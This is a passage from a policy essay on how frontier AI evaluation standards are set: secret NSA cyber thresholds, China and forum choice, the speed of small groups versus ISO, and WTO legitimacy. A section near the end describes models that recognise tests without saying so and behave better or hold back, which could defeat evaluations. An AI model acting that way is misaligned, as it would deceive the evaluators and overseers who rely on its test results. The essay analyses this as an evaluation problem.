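The NSA is a sensible choice to test whether a model could break into well-defended networks, since few organisations know more about doing so. The objection is that nobody outside the government can tell whether it has tested the model well. The order is ambiguous about whether the NSA's director only sets the threshold or also decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Mingyan Liu, reads the order as giving the director both powers and warns that no qualified outsider could catch a mistake.

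Such mistakes are easy to make, since a poor prompt can make a capable model look weak. If CAISI made this error in a public report, a university or the model's developer could repeat the test and object. If the NSA made it in a classified report, the developer might release the model without the extra precautions, and the public would not learn why. If the NSA instead mistook a harmless model for a dangerous one, the error would delay the model, and its developer would struggle to challenge a test it could not see.

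CISA might provide a check, since it helps design the benchmarking and its director advises on the threshold. But the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal think tank. It is also unclear how much the NSA has tested unreleased models. Kosiba, an NSA official, told Defense One (2026) in August that there were many conversations with AI companies but did not say whether any company had given the agency an unreleased model.

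Liu proposes bringing in independent assessors who already have security clearances. The Defense Department would choose them from the federally funded research centres, non-profit organisations that do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. Examples are MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services for official use.

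A check by a second group of experts would be an improvement, because they could find errors without exposing the tests. It would also take time, and the review lasts no more than 30 days. The assessors could save some of that time by checking the benchmarks and the threshold once, in advance, rather than for every model.

The centres that Liu names would not be fully independent, however, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would have no financial stake in a particular AI company, but they might hesitate to tell their main customer that its standard was wrong. Requiring them to report disagreements to Congress, in a classified session if necessary, would strengthen the check.

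### Why allies might be unable to use a secret threshold

Other governments can't easily adopt a threshold that the American government can use but keeps secret. American allies were among those waiting to see the framework in August, Axios reported, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. Liu proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. If those criteria covered foreign governments, an allied institute would at least know how to qualify.

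Access to the models would solve only part of the problem. The United States could show the threshold to its closest intelligence partners, but those partners could not explain it to their own companies or write it into a public law. A European regulator, for instance, could hardly fine a developer for exceeding a threshold that the developer was not allowed to know.

Allies could instead accept the NSA's verdict on each model without seeing the test. This would be quick, and it might suit a small country with no laboratory of its own. But that country would have to trust an American intelligence agency's judgement of American companies' products, and it could not tell if the threshold changed.

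There is still a reasonable argument for keeping a threshold secret. A developer that knows the exact line might train its model to score just below it, and an adversary might learn which abilities the NSA can detect. Both risks are smaller if the government publishes the threshold in general terms, such as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and keeps the tasks and the exact passing score secret. Other governments could then apply the same threshold with their own secret tasks.

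## Whether rivalry with China explains the shift

The need for secrecy can justify restricting access to test questions, but it does not explain why allied governments also write the methods and reporting rules without China. The obvious suspicion is that they want to exclude China, and American politicians have made many statements that encourage this suspicion. But calling this a shift assumes that the work used to belong to other bodies, which is doubtful.

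### Forum shifting and forum shopping

Forum shifting means moving an issue from one international venue to another to change who decides or what they decide. Helfer (2009), in *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System*, calls this regime shifting. In the classic case, many developing countries disliked TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on patents and other intellectual property. They and their allies therefore took the issue to bodies dealing with public health, biodiversity, plant genetic resources and human rights, where they expected more sympathy. Some of those bodies produced new treaties, and others issued non-binding declarations that challenged the trade rules.

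Forum shopping means choosing among venues that are already open. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, studied countries that could take a trade complaint to the World Trade Organization, take it to a regional body or not file it at all. Busch argued that a country considers which venue is most likely to rule in its favour, how useful the precedent will be later, and whether other countries could use that precedent in their own complaints. A country may therefore prefer a regional ruling, which affects only some of its trading partners.

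The same reasoning could apply to AI. If ISO set a threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, any government, including China's, could cite it against an American company. A threshold agreed in the Network would carry weight mainly among allies.

### Did anything move?

The World Trade Organization already had rules on patents when developing countries took the subject to other bodies. ISO and IEC had no comparable rules on frontier evaluation for Britain and the United States to move. SC 42 had been meeting for more than five years when the two countries announced their institutes, but it had no known project on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

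The Network's founders did not present it as a replacement for ISO either. Adan and colleagues noted that the founders said at Seoul that they wanted to accelerate international standards on AI safety. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* likewise proposed several tracks that could run in parallel, with the institutes keeping them consistent. "Shift" is therefore the wrong word in the case of ISO and IEC, because governments began new work in a new place.

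Part of the political discussion did move to a setting without China. China attended the Bletchley summit and signed its declaration. In June 2026, G7 leaders discussed standards for advanced models with AI executives over lunch in Évian, France. The French hosts had brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the summit, but not China.

The second change concerns who leads testing within the US government. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) observe that Executive Order 14409 left NIST with only a consultative role while the Treasury and the security agencies took charge. Neither change took anything from ISO or IEC, but both reduced the number of people with a say.

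### Five explanations and what each predicts

Governments still had to choose where to do the new work, and they chose small groups. Rivalry with China is one possible reason. Others are the pace of AI development, the need for secrecy, American domestic politics and the lack of any body already doing this work.

| Explanation | What we should see if it were the main cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|
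| Rivalry with China | Officials give China as the reason, treat allies differently and pull back from bodies where China votes | Officials often mention China, but the United States stayed in SC 42 and for a time cut off allies too |
| The pace of AI | Small groups publish long before ISO or IEC could | Anthropic had a policy in 2023, but the Network needed 20 months for its first guide |
| Secrecy | Groups close only the dangerous material, and close it to most allies as well | This fits the NSA's tests, but the Network used public tasks and published its guide |
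| US domestic politics | The venues change when the president does | The Network kept its ten members under Trump, but the security agencies gained power |
| No earlier home | New groups take on work that nobody was doing, while ISO and IEC carry on as before | Both happened |

The lack of an earlier group on frontier AI evaluation is the explanation that best fits the record, but it leaves much unexplained. ISO and IEC can create groups for new subjects, as they did with their subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces, so somebody could have proposed one on frontier evaluation in 2023.

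A likely reason nobody did is that very few people could have done the work. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation, and the leading developers cooperated mainly with the American and British institutes. Adan and colleagues suggest that the companies did so partly because they were based in those countries and were therefore more exposed to pressure from the two governments. They advise against extending this access to the whole Network, because some members might have weaker cybersecurity and the companies would probably object. So the group that could test the most advanced models was smaller than the Network, for reasons that would have applied even if China had been an American ally.

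### What American officials have said about China

In September 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, described the aim of the Network's first meeting as "close, thoughtful coordination with our allies and like-minded partners", according to Claims Journal (2024). Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was more direct, saying in a recorded message to the meeting that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road", TIME reported. His remark shows that at least one powerful supporter saw the Network as part of a contest with China, though he did not control the guest list.

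The Trump administration wrote the rivalry with China into official policy in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July. A section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" recommends that the State and Commerce departments use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to argue for American values and against authoritarian influence. This is a plan to compete within these bodies, which is close to the opposite of forum shifting, so the section does not support the common claim that the United States wants to take AI standards away from bodies that include China.

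China is also only one of the complaints in that section, along with burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct that promote "cultural agendas". Tech Policy Press thought the other two annoyed the administration more than Chinese influence did. The list of bodies supports this reading, since it includes the OECD and the G7, neither of which has China as a member, and does not mention ISO or IEC. The one specific charge against China is that its companies tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, which have little to do with testing frontier models.

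Elsewhere in the plan, the White House said it wanted allies to agree on export controls among themselves so that the United States would not have to rely only on "multilateral treaty bodies". Officials were evidently willing to put a preference for small groups in writing, but they did not do so for safety testing.

The plan is better evidence of rivalry over markets. It proposes exporting American standards together with chips and models to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) calls opposition to Chinese influence a recurring theme of the plan.

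CAISI's instructions also treat China as a competitor. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) told CAISI to assess the capabilities of "adversary AI systems", look for backdoors and foreign influence in them, and follow the international competition in AI. These instructions give the agency reason to test Chinese models but little reason to design tests with Chinese experts. But CAISI also aims for American dominance of international standards, which would be hard to achieve in ISO if the United States left.

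### Who kept China out of the Network?

No member government seems to have explained publicly why China is not in the Network. Elmgren and Guest wrote in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* in November 2024 that the hosts had not invited China to San Francisco, and that some American officials had reportedly opposed its presence even at Bletchley. Two months before the San Francisco meeting, Raimondo said officials were still working out which scientists might come, and DigiChina found that individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. The organisers were apparently willing to include Chinese experts but much less willing to give the Chinese government a seat.

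Just before the meeting, Adan and colleagues called China the clearest example of a rival that members might not want to work with, and mentioned American concerns that China could misuse AI. Their view fits the reports about Bletchley, but it is informed opinion from outside government rather than a statement of policy.

China had reasons of its own to stay away. Elmgren and Guest pointed out that copying an institution invented by Britain and the United States would not suit a country that wanted to lead. It would also be embarrassing to create an institute to join a Western club and then not be invited. If Beijing expected a refusal, it may have delayed creating an institute, and not having one then gave the members a reason not to invite it.

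The Chinese complaints show the same ambivalence. In *Can't leave China out of AI*, published in the state-owned newspaper *China Daily*, the scholars Li and Li (2024) insisted that China should not be excluded from setting global norms for AI. But they also wrote that China's absence reflected its intention to keep its distance from efforts centred on the West. Their article is not an official statement, but senior officials have made a milder version of the first point. On the day of the Évian lunch, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for a global AI organisation that any country could join, according to Quartz (2026).

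China, too, chooses forums that suit its interests. According to ANSI (2025), China's action plan of July 2025 supports work through international standards organisations, where it has a vote. In July 2026 a Chinese state research institute used an ITU summit to invite organisations worldwide to pool their tests of AI models. A Chinese official who prefers the UN and an American official who prefers the Network may both believe what they say about inclusion or expertise, but each is also choosing the forum where their country has more influence.

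### When Washington shut out its allies

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable models. Axios reported that the company needed a licence to export them or transfer them within the United States. The ban covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide.

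An official told Axios that Mythos had to stay restricted until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable became available to the public worldwide again. Mythos returned only for a select group of government-approved organisations based in the United States, Newsday reported. Anthropic was then working with officials to include international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

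Acting in a hurry, the administration applied the ban to all foreigners, including its closest partners. If it had been worried only about China, it could have exempted Britain, Canada and Japan. The ban doesn't rule out rivalry as a motive, since officials may have feared that China would get at the models through a careless company in an allied country. Access to a model is separate from a seat in a standards group, but a government that cannot use a model can contribute little to testing it.

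The ban also helps explain what the companies said in Évian five days later. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, quoted in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane spoke of a forum for democratic countries and hoped its standards would help those countries keep access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). The companies wanted to reassure foreign customers who had just lost two products overnight. As Brookings points out, they also wanted to avoid different rules in every country.

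Accounts of the lunch differ on China. PYMNTS reported that the executives wanted to exclude it from the coalition. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, in The Next Web, cites a source who said Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a narrower proposal for trade in chips and critical components that excludes China. The narrower version seems more reliable because it describes what one named person proposed. It would still exclude China from the part of the plan that involves the most money.

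### The American distance from universal bodies

The United States has limited its involvement in universal AI forums in general. In July 2026, when all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the United States took part at working level. A senior adviser from the White House science office spoke on its behalf, mainly about adoption and economic growth.

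A refusal to sit in the same bodies as China may not explain the shift. A government determined to beat China in these bodies would probably send more people to them, but the administration has instead made deep cuts to the State Department. Kenton Thibaut, in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, welcomed the action plan's aim of countering China but noted that the cuts affected many of the staff who knew these forums best.

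Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, call Washington "leery of multilateral fora" but argue that rivalry is the reason it should take part. They argue that a country that sets standards gives its companies an advantage abroad, so staying away would leave that advantage to China. Their argument exposes a weakness in the rivalry explanation, because we cannot predict from rivalry alone whether a government worried about China will leave a universal body, stay and oppose China there, or form its own group. It could reasonably do any of the three.

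The United States seems to object to bodies whose agenda it cannot control, whether the obstacle is China, the European Union or a majority of developing countries. It does not object to large groups when it leads them. At a Washington summit in June 2026, it signed a joint statement on AI with 34 other countries.

The best-known evidence against the rivalry explanation is continued American work in SC 42, and in its parent committee even when China was the host. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because a country choosing forums to suit its interests would also keep its seat in the universal body, watch what its rival proposed there, and take the most important subjects elsewhere.

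### How much rivalry explains in each venue

Rivalry is probably the main reason China is still not a member of the Network. China now has a counterpart institute, and Chinese evaluators could have helped with the Network's tests in Mandarin and Cantonese at little risk to anyone's secrets. Rivalry explains much less about why the Network is small. If China were as friendly to the United States as Japan is, the Network would probably have 11 members, still far fewer than a universal body such as ISO. Rivalry also cannot explain why India is not a member.

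For the security agencies, secrecy matters more than rivalry with China. Even if China had no AI industry, the NSA would keep tests based on its own hacking methods secret from Russia, criminals and most allies. Competition with China adds urgency. Domestic politics probably also helps explain why these agencies lead. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* notes that the White House plan never uses the phrase "AI safety" and recasts similar concerns as matters of reliability and national security. Once a government describes a danger as a national security matter, its security agencies have a strong claim to deal with it.

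Rivalry with China played little obvious part in the founding of the Frontier Model Forum, whose first members were simply four American companies with leading models. It has mattered more to the Forum since three of them began using it to detect copying by Chinese competitors. It plays a larger part in the proposals for an American-led standards body, because OpenAI presented its plan to Washington partly as a way to spread American technology. But the companies also wanted uniform rules and uninterrupted sales, which are aims separate from the rivalry.

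Rivalry helps to explain why the United States wants to stay in ISO and IEC and lead there. It does not explain why frontier evaluation is missing from their work, since nobody seems to have proposed it. Standards for AI agents could provide a better test. The Network plans to work on testing agents next, and Tanner and colleagues report that some experts think the United States and China may split over agent standards. If China proposed an agent-testing method in SC 42, and the United States opposed it there while supporting much the same method in the Network, that would be far stronger evidence of rivalry than anything in the record so far.

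## Whether small groups work faster and know more

A government with no quarrel with China might still prefer to write frontier standards in a small group. A few members with similar views should agree sooner. Institutes and companies that test advanced models should know more about testing than delegates to a general standards committee. The science also changes quickly, so a standard needs frequent revision, and ten members can probably approve a revision faster than forty. If all of this is true, small groups would produce better standards sooner.

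### Fort's comparison of three groups

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), Kristina Fort compared three groups that could write frontier AI standards with the institutes' help. Fort rated each on responsiveness (how quickly it could write and revise a standard), legitimacy (whether countries and other stakeholders would trust the result) and expertise.

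| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Process and management, measurement and product testing, such as safety thresholds |
| United States and China, possibly with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Process and management, such as incident response plans |
| All SC 42 members | Low | High | Low | Terminology and interfaces |

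Fort expected the Seoul signatories to be quick because they are few and fairly like-minded. Adding China could have mixed effects. The United States and China both have reason to reduce a dangerous race between them, but China might not want to join a forum made up mainly of US partners. Fort suggested that in that case one American and one Chinese institute could negotiate alone. SC 42 scored low on responsiveness because its procedures are slow and it normally reviews standards only every five years.

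These ratings are Fort's judgements, made without timing any projects or testing what delegates knew. The explanations are also sometimes milder than the scores. The table rates the Seoul signatories' legitimacy "low", for instance, but the text says only that their exclusivity "might slightly decrease" it. Fort also did not rate an industry forum or a security agency, though such bodies now do much of the work on safety standards.

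### How long four texts took

The dates of the four texts below give a rough check on whether small groups work faster. The texts come from SC 42, the European Union, the Network and the Frontier Model Forum.

| Text | First public step | Publication | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of testing AI systems | Proposal, 7 January 2022 | 3 November 2025 | Almost 46 months |
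| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | First plenary, 30 September 2024 | 10 July 2025 | Just over 9 months |
| The Network's guide to automated evaluation | Workshop, December 2025 | July 2026 | About 7 months |
| The Forum's report on risk taxonomy and thresholds | Issue brief, 7 February 2025 | 18 June 2025 | Just over 4 months |

The SC 42 project seems to have changed numbers. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC NP TS 12831* records the January 2022 proposal, whose scope matches, word for word, the one ISO/IEC later gave for TS 42119-2.

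The starting dates make the small groups look faster than they were, because both groups could draw on earlier work. The Network began its guide with a workshop in San Diego, but the American institute was already writing a draft it could use, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The Forum started with a brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), but companies had been publishing thresholds since 2023. A stricter count for the Network, from its first meeting, gives 20 months. That is still less than half the time SC 42 took, so the small groups were faster.

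SC 42's overview was one of several slow projects. Its companion on verification and validation began in November 2022, according to *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. It reached the formal approval stage 39 months later, in February 2026. The overview project started ten months before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2026, SC 42's project on testing generative AI had produced only a working group's draft.

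Drafting and comments took most of the time, so the number of countries voting was not the main cause of the delay. The final ballot on the overview opened on 9 June 2025, 41 months after the proposal (ISO/IEC, 2025). The vote took eight weeks, and publication followed three months later. Limiting the vote to ten countries would have saved a few weeks at most. A smaller group might also have finished the drafting and comments sooner, but the dates don't show by how much.

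The EU code is some evidence against the view that only small groups are fast, since nearly 1,000 participants contributed to it. But a small team of independent experts drafted it, and the AI Act set a deadline of May 2025, which they missed by about two months. Many people can comment on a text without delaying it much if a few people draft it and someone has the authority to end the discussion.

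### What the faster texts left undecided

Of the four reports, the Frontier Model Forum's took the least time and contained the fewest decisions. The Forum surveyed its members' thresholds and sorted them into capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards, and acceptable deployment thresholds, which determine whether those safeguards are good enough for release. It did not set a level for either.

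It also left open which baseline to measure risk against, though any common threshold would need one. Suppose one company has already released a model that doubles a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus, and a second company has built an equally capable one. If the second company measures risk against the world before either model existed, its model looks very dangerous. If it measures only the risk added now that the first model is out, it can conclude that releasing its own changes little. The Forum noted that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others go ahead, and that a moving one could lead to "risk creep". Six competing companies would probably have needed more than four months to choose between the two baselines.

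The Network was more specific. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends, for example, that evaluators divide their test questions into three separate sets:

- two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves
- 70–80% of the questions for improving the prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final test, which evaluators should not look at while tuning

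This prevents evaluators from adjusting their method until it works on the questions they will report, and an outsider could check whether they had followed the advice. But the Network wrote its advice as things evaluators "should" do, and it didn't explain how to interpret the results, so an evaluator could follow the whole guide and still not know whether a score was cause for concern.

SC 42's overview contains requirements as well as guidance, so a buyer could ask a supplier to conform to it. The 34-page text applies an existing series of software testing standards to AI (ISO/IEC, 2025), so SC 42 had to fit a new subject into older rules, which the Forum and the Network did not have to do. SC 42's extra years did not produce an answer to the hardest question, which is when a model is too dangerous to release, because the overview did not have to settle it.

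The EU code has the most force of the four because of its link to the AI Act. It requires valid and reproducible evaluations but gives much less detail on how to carry them out. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* tries to supply that detail, and calls the science "nascent and evolving". The drafters finished in nine months partly because they could require evaluations and leave the methods to others.

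Groups with similar members still have difficult disagreements. At Versailles, Germany and the United Kingdom both objected to a proposal, with a Korean editor, for a template on the ethical implications of AI applications, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024). In the Network, allies agreed on what to record but not on whether a test needs a theory of how harm would happen. They might agree on a threshold faster than SC 42 could, but they have not yet tried.

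There is less evidence on how quickly small groups revise their texts. By mid-2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all published second-generation safety frameworks, so individual companies do update their rules. The Frontier Model Forum called its April 2025 report on capability assessments a snapshot of current practice, but its list of publications up to the end of July 2026 shows no second edition. It published briefs on new subjects instead. The Network's guide is too recent to judge. Small groups may well be able to revise their texts quickly, but so far they have mostly written new ones.

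### Who knows how to test a frontier model

The case for small groups is stronger on knowledge than on speed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three ways to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, and people who had never tested a model would struggle to write such a paper.

The easiest method is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology tests, it probably adds no biological risk. If it scores higher, the developer can test whether it can supply a skill that experts think an attacker lacks, such as practical laboratory work. If it can, the developer can simulate a large part of the attack and measure how much the model helps. Developers don't always follow this order, and the Forum added that any other method that rigorously connects evidence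 to conclusions about safety "may be equally valid". This advice is reasonable for experts but would be hard to enforce as a standard.

Fort rated SC 42's expertise as low because its members are general standards organisations, which mostly lack deep knowledge of AI. This fairly describes the national bodies that vote, but it is probably too harsh on the working groups, where experts appointed by those bodies draft the standards. Some of these experts work for companies that build advanced models, such as Alibaba Cloud.

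Expertise in this field also depends on things that a clever delegate cannot simply learn from a book. Some of these could reach SC 42 through a national delegation, and others could not:

| Resource | Who has it | What a delegation could bring to SC 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Developers, and some institutes by agreement | Lessons from the tests, but not the access |
| Computing power | Developers, and institutes to varying degrees | Results from trying out a draft method at home |
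| Specialist staff | Developers and the better-funded institutes | The people themselves, as appointed experts |
| Experts with security clearances | Security agencies and some institutes | Only what they can write in unclassified form |

The Network's members differ widely in resources and expertise. According to UK AISI's summary, France's institute wrote its advice on priorities for evaluators with limited "time, compute, access and expertise". The Network also left open whether a version of an evaluation that uses less computing power counts as good practice. A few companies and the American and British institutes hold much of the deepest knowledge. Membership in the Network does not give Kenya that knowledge, and neither would a vote in SC 42.

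An institute cannot join SC 42 directly, but Fort explains that it could advise its country's member organisation and seek a place for one of its specialists in a working group. In August 2024 every country with an institute was already a participating member. The European Union has an institute-like AI Office but was not a participating member because it is not a country. A specialist from the British institute could therefore help draft a rule on test logs without giving anyone else access to the models the institute had tested.

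Fort also thought an institute could give a national standards body a well-informed view of the public interest. A body that depends on local companies for technical advice may end up representing those companies. The main obstacle is staff time. Institutes had done little in SC 42 when Fort wrote, most had no mandate for it, and the people best able to draft a testing standard are often busy testing models. Governments could fix this by paying for more staff and telling them to take part, which would be much easier than persuading companies to give every SC 42 member access to unreleased models.

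The need for expertise is a good reason to include institutes and developers, but a weaker reason to exclude other countries, unless their presence would stop the experts from speaking freely or finishing in time.

### The danger of agreeing too soon

Agreeing quickly on an evaluation method helps only if the method is sound. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for international rules and found that researchers generally regard evaluation as an immature science, or even an art. Nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. They also quote the British institute's own warning that evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe.

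Models that behave differently when they recognise a test make this problem worse. Evaluators can sometimes tell that a model has recognised a test because its written reasoning mentions it. But a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and in July 2026 the Network described measuring this hidden awareness as an open line of research.

Suppose a committee had written a standard under which evaluators discard results only when the model says it is being tested. A model that noticed the test without saying so, and behaved better than usual, would pass, and its developer could cite the standard as proof that the evaluation was done properly. If a law referred to that standard, even a developer that knew of the flaw would have a reason to keep using the method.

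If a model could recognise a test for a dangerous ability and hold back, its failure would also be much less reassuring to evaluators. This weakens part of an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti, which Scholefield and colleagues report. Righetti argues that a model which fails such a test is likely to be safe in that respect, whereas one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well might still be unable to help a beginner build a weapon.

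A sensible number can become a bad rule if a standard makes it compulsory. The Network noted that its 70–80% share for tuning is only a rule of thumb and that evaluators with a very large set of questions would not need to use so many. Under a compulsory share, an evaluator with 10,000 questions would have to use at least 7,000 for tuning when a few hundred might be enough. The Network also warned in the same guide that what is supposedly the same model may have materially different capabilities when run by different providers. A rule that identified a model only by its name could therefore attach a good result to a version that nobody had tested.

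Some standards need not wait. A requirement to record the model's version, the provider, the settings and the full logs would remain useful even if the tests changed. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards require developers to justify their thresholds, explain how they handle uncertainty and use other methods alongside model evaluations. A developer could meet these requirements with today's tests and replace the tests when better ones appear. A compulsory list of benchmarks or a fixed passing score would be much riskier.

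Small groups run this risk too, and because they work faster, they have more chances to make the mistake. A regulator or a large buyer could write the Network's guide into a contract next year, and suppliers would then have a reason to keep the guide unchanged. The Network could correct its text faster than SC 42 could, but it could not change contracts that already cited the old version.

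## Legitimacy and worldwide adoption

Even if ten governments quickly write a good testing standard, most countries will have had no part in it. Some will object, and some may adopt the standard anyway.

People may regard a rule as legitimate because those it affects had a fair say in it, directly or through a representative, or because it serves them well, for example by making a dangerous release less likely. Uptake is separate from legitimacy and means only that governments and companies use the rule, whatever they think of it.

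*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* combines legitimacy and adoption by making endorsement by all relevant countries part of legitimacy. Keeping them separate is clearer, because a country can follow a rule it resents or approve of a rule and never use it.

A standard can spread worldwide even if most countries had no say in it, as happened with the early internet. In the 1980s ISO developed a family of protocols for connecting computers, called Open Systems Interconnection. Many countries had a say in these protocols and several governments backed them, but most networks never used them. They adopted TCP/IP instead, which a small group of researchers had developed with money from the US Defense Department, and it served its users well.

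Twelve AI developers have safety frameworks, but it isn't clear that these frameworks have either kind of legitimacy. The public had little say in them, and nobody has shown how much danger they prevent. A rule can also serve people well even if the public had no fair say in it and few adopt it. Anthropic's nuclear classifier, for example, may make everyone a little safer even if no other company copies it.

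### What trade law adds to a universal standard

An international standard has a legal advantage regardless of its quality. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers compulsory rules for products. Under Article 2.4, a country writing such a rule must base it on a relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly finished, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. If the rule follows the standard and serves an aim such as safety or national security, Article 2.5 requires WTO judges to presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless the complaining country proves otherwise.

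Peru used Article 2.4 to win a case against the European Union in 2002. The EU reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, but a worldwide food standard allowed sellers to use the name for Peruvian fish with a suitable label. An ISO standard for frontier AI could give the same kind of argument to a small exporter facing a much larger market, and also to China.

The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees it adopted six principles for developing international standards, which apply to the AI venues roughly as follows:

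| Principle | What it requires | SC 42 | The Network | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Outsiders can follow the work and comment on drafts | Mostly, through national bodies | Partly: the guide is free, but there is no known procedure for comments | Partly: finished papers are free |
| Openness | Standards bodies from every WTO member can join | Yes | No | No, only companies can join |
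| Impartiality and consensus | Everyone can contribute, and nobody gets special treatment | Yes, with a right of appeal | Only among ten members | Only among six companies |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Standards meet real needs and keep up with science | Weak on frontier models | Strong on test methods | Strong on company practice |
| Coherence | Bodies avoid duplicating each other's work | Mostly, through formal links with other bodies | Partly: its guide overlaps with SC 42's testing work | Partly: its papers overlap with the Network's work |
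| Development dimension | Poorer countries get help to take part | Partly: they can join, but sending experts is expensive | Little: Kenya is the only African member | None evident |

SC 42 does best overall but badly on relevance, because it has no text on dangerous capabilities. It is also less transparent than it could be. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* points out that most ISO and IEC standards are behind a paywall because the two bodies depend on selling them. Anyone can read the Network's guide for free.

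The way the Network admits members would probably be enough to stop the WTO from treating its standards as international. In 2012, Mexico argued before the WTO's Appellate Body that American rules for "dolphin-safe" tuna labels should have followed an international standard. The judges decided that the group behind that standard was not open enough, because a new country could join only if the existing members agreed by consensus to invite it. The Network has no published rule for joining.

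Suppose Japan allowed imports of household robots only if their AI models had passed tests that followed the Network's guide. The rule would not be illegal merely because an exclusive group had written the guide. But Japan would lose the presumption in its favour, and it would have to notify other WTO members if the rule could significantly affect trade. China could then complain that the rule treated Chinese robots worse than others or restricted trade more than necessary.

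If SC 42 had finished its standard on testing generative AI by then, China could also argue that Japan should have used it. Under the sardines ruling, China would have to prove that the ISO text was good enough for Japan's purpose. That would be difficult if Japan was worried about biological weapons and the ISO text covered only how to plan and report a test. ISO currently has no standard on dangerous capabilities, so Article 2.4 hardly restricts what a country can require there.

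Two other limits weaken the legal argument. The agreement covers goods, while companies mostly sell access to frontier models as an online service. The WTO's separate agreement on services also favours standards from bodies open to every member, but its obligations are looser and depend on which sectors a country has opened to foreign competition.

The other limit is enforcement. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. A country that loses a case can therefore appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. The EU, China and some other members have agreed on a substitute among themselves, but the United States has not joined it. An American import rule based on a secret NSA threshold would probably survive a challenge, even though it would be hard to defend.

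### Why excluded countries object

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, has said that small states often get no chance to comment on rules that affect them. An interviewer questioned her at a summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she said that a frontier developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the developer's models in an emergency. She wanted the kill switch to be a condition of the sale.

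The Network's guide does not cover compensation or emergency shutdown because its members set out to improve measurement. A country that buys all its AI from abroad might reasonably have started with those topics. Leaving such countries out therefore affects which problems a standard addresses, as well as who gets credit for it.

Leaving countries out can also make the tests worse. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. The Network's own exercise in ten languages found that the strength of safeguards varied by language. Speakers of untested languages have good reason to want their governments involved.

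Few of these governments could run a large testing programme alone, and a vote in SC 42 would not give them the computing power to do so. According to Tanner and colleagues, the same panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and the rest of the world shares the remaining 10%.

Including every country could also shift discussion away from safety. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building is an understandable priority for a country with few computers and technical staff. But the governments' ranking suggests that a universal forum might spend much of its time on access to AI and little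 on deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

### Can exclusive rules spread anyway?

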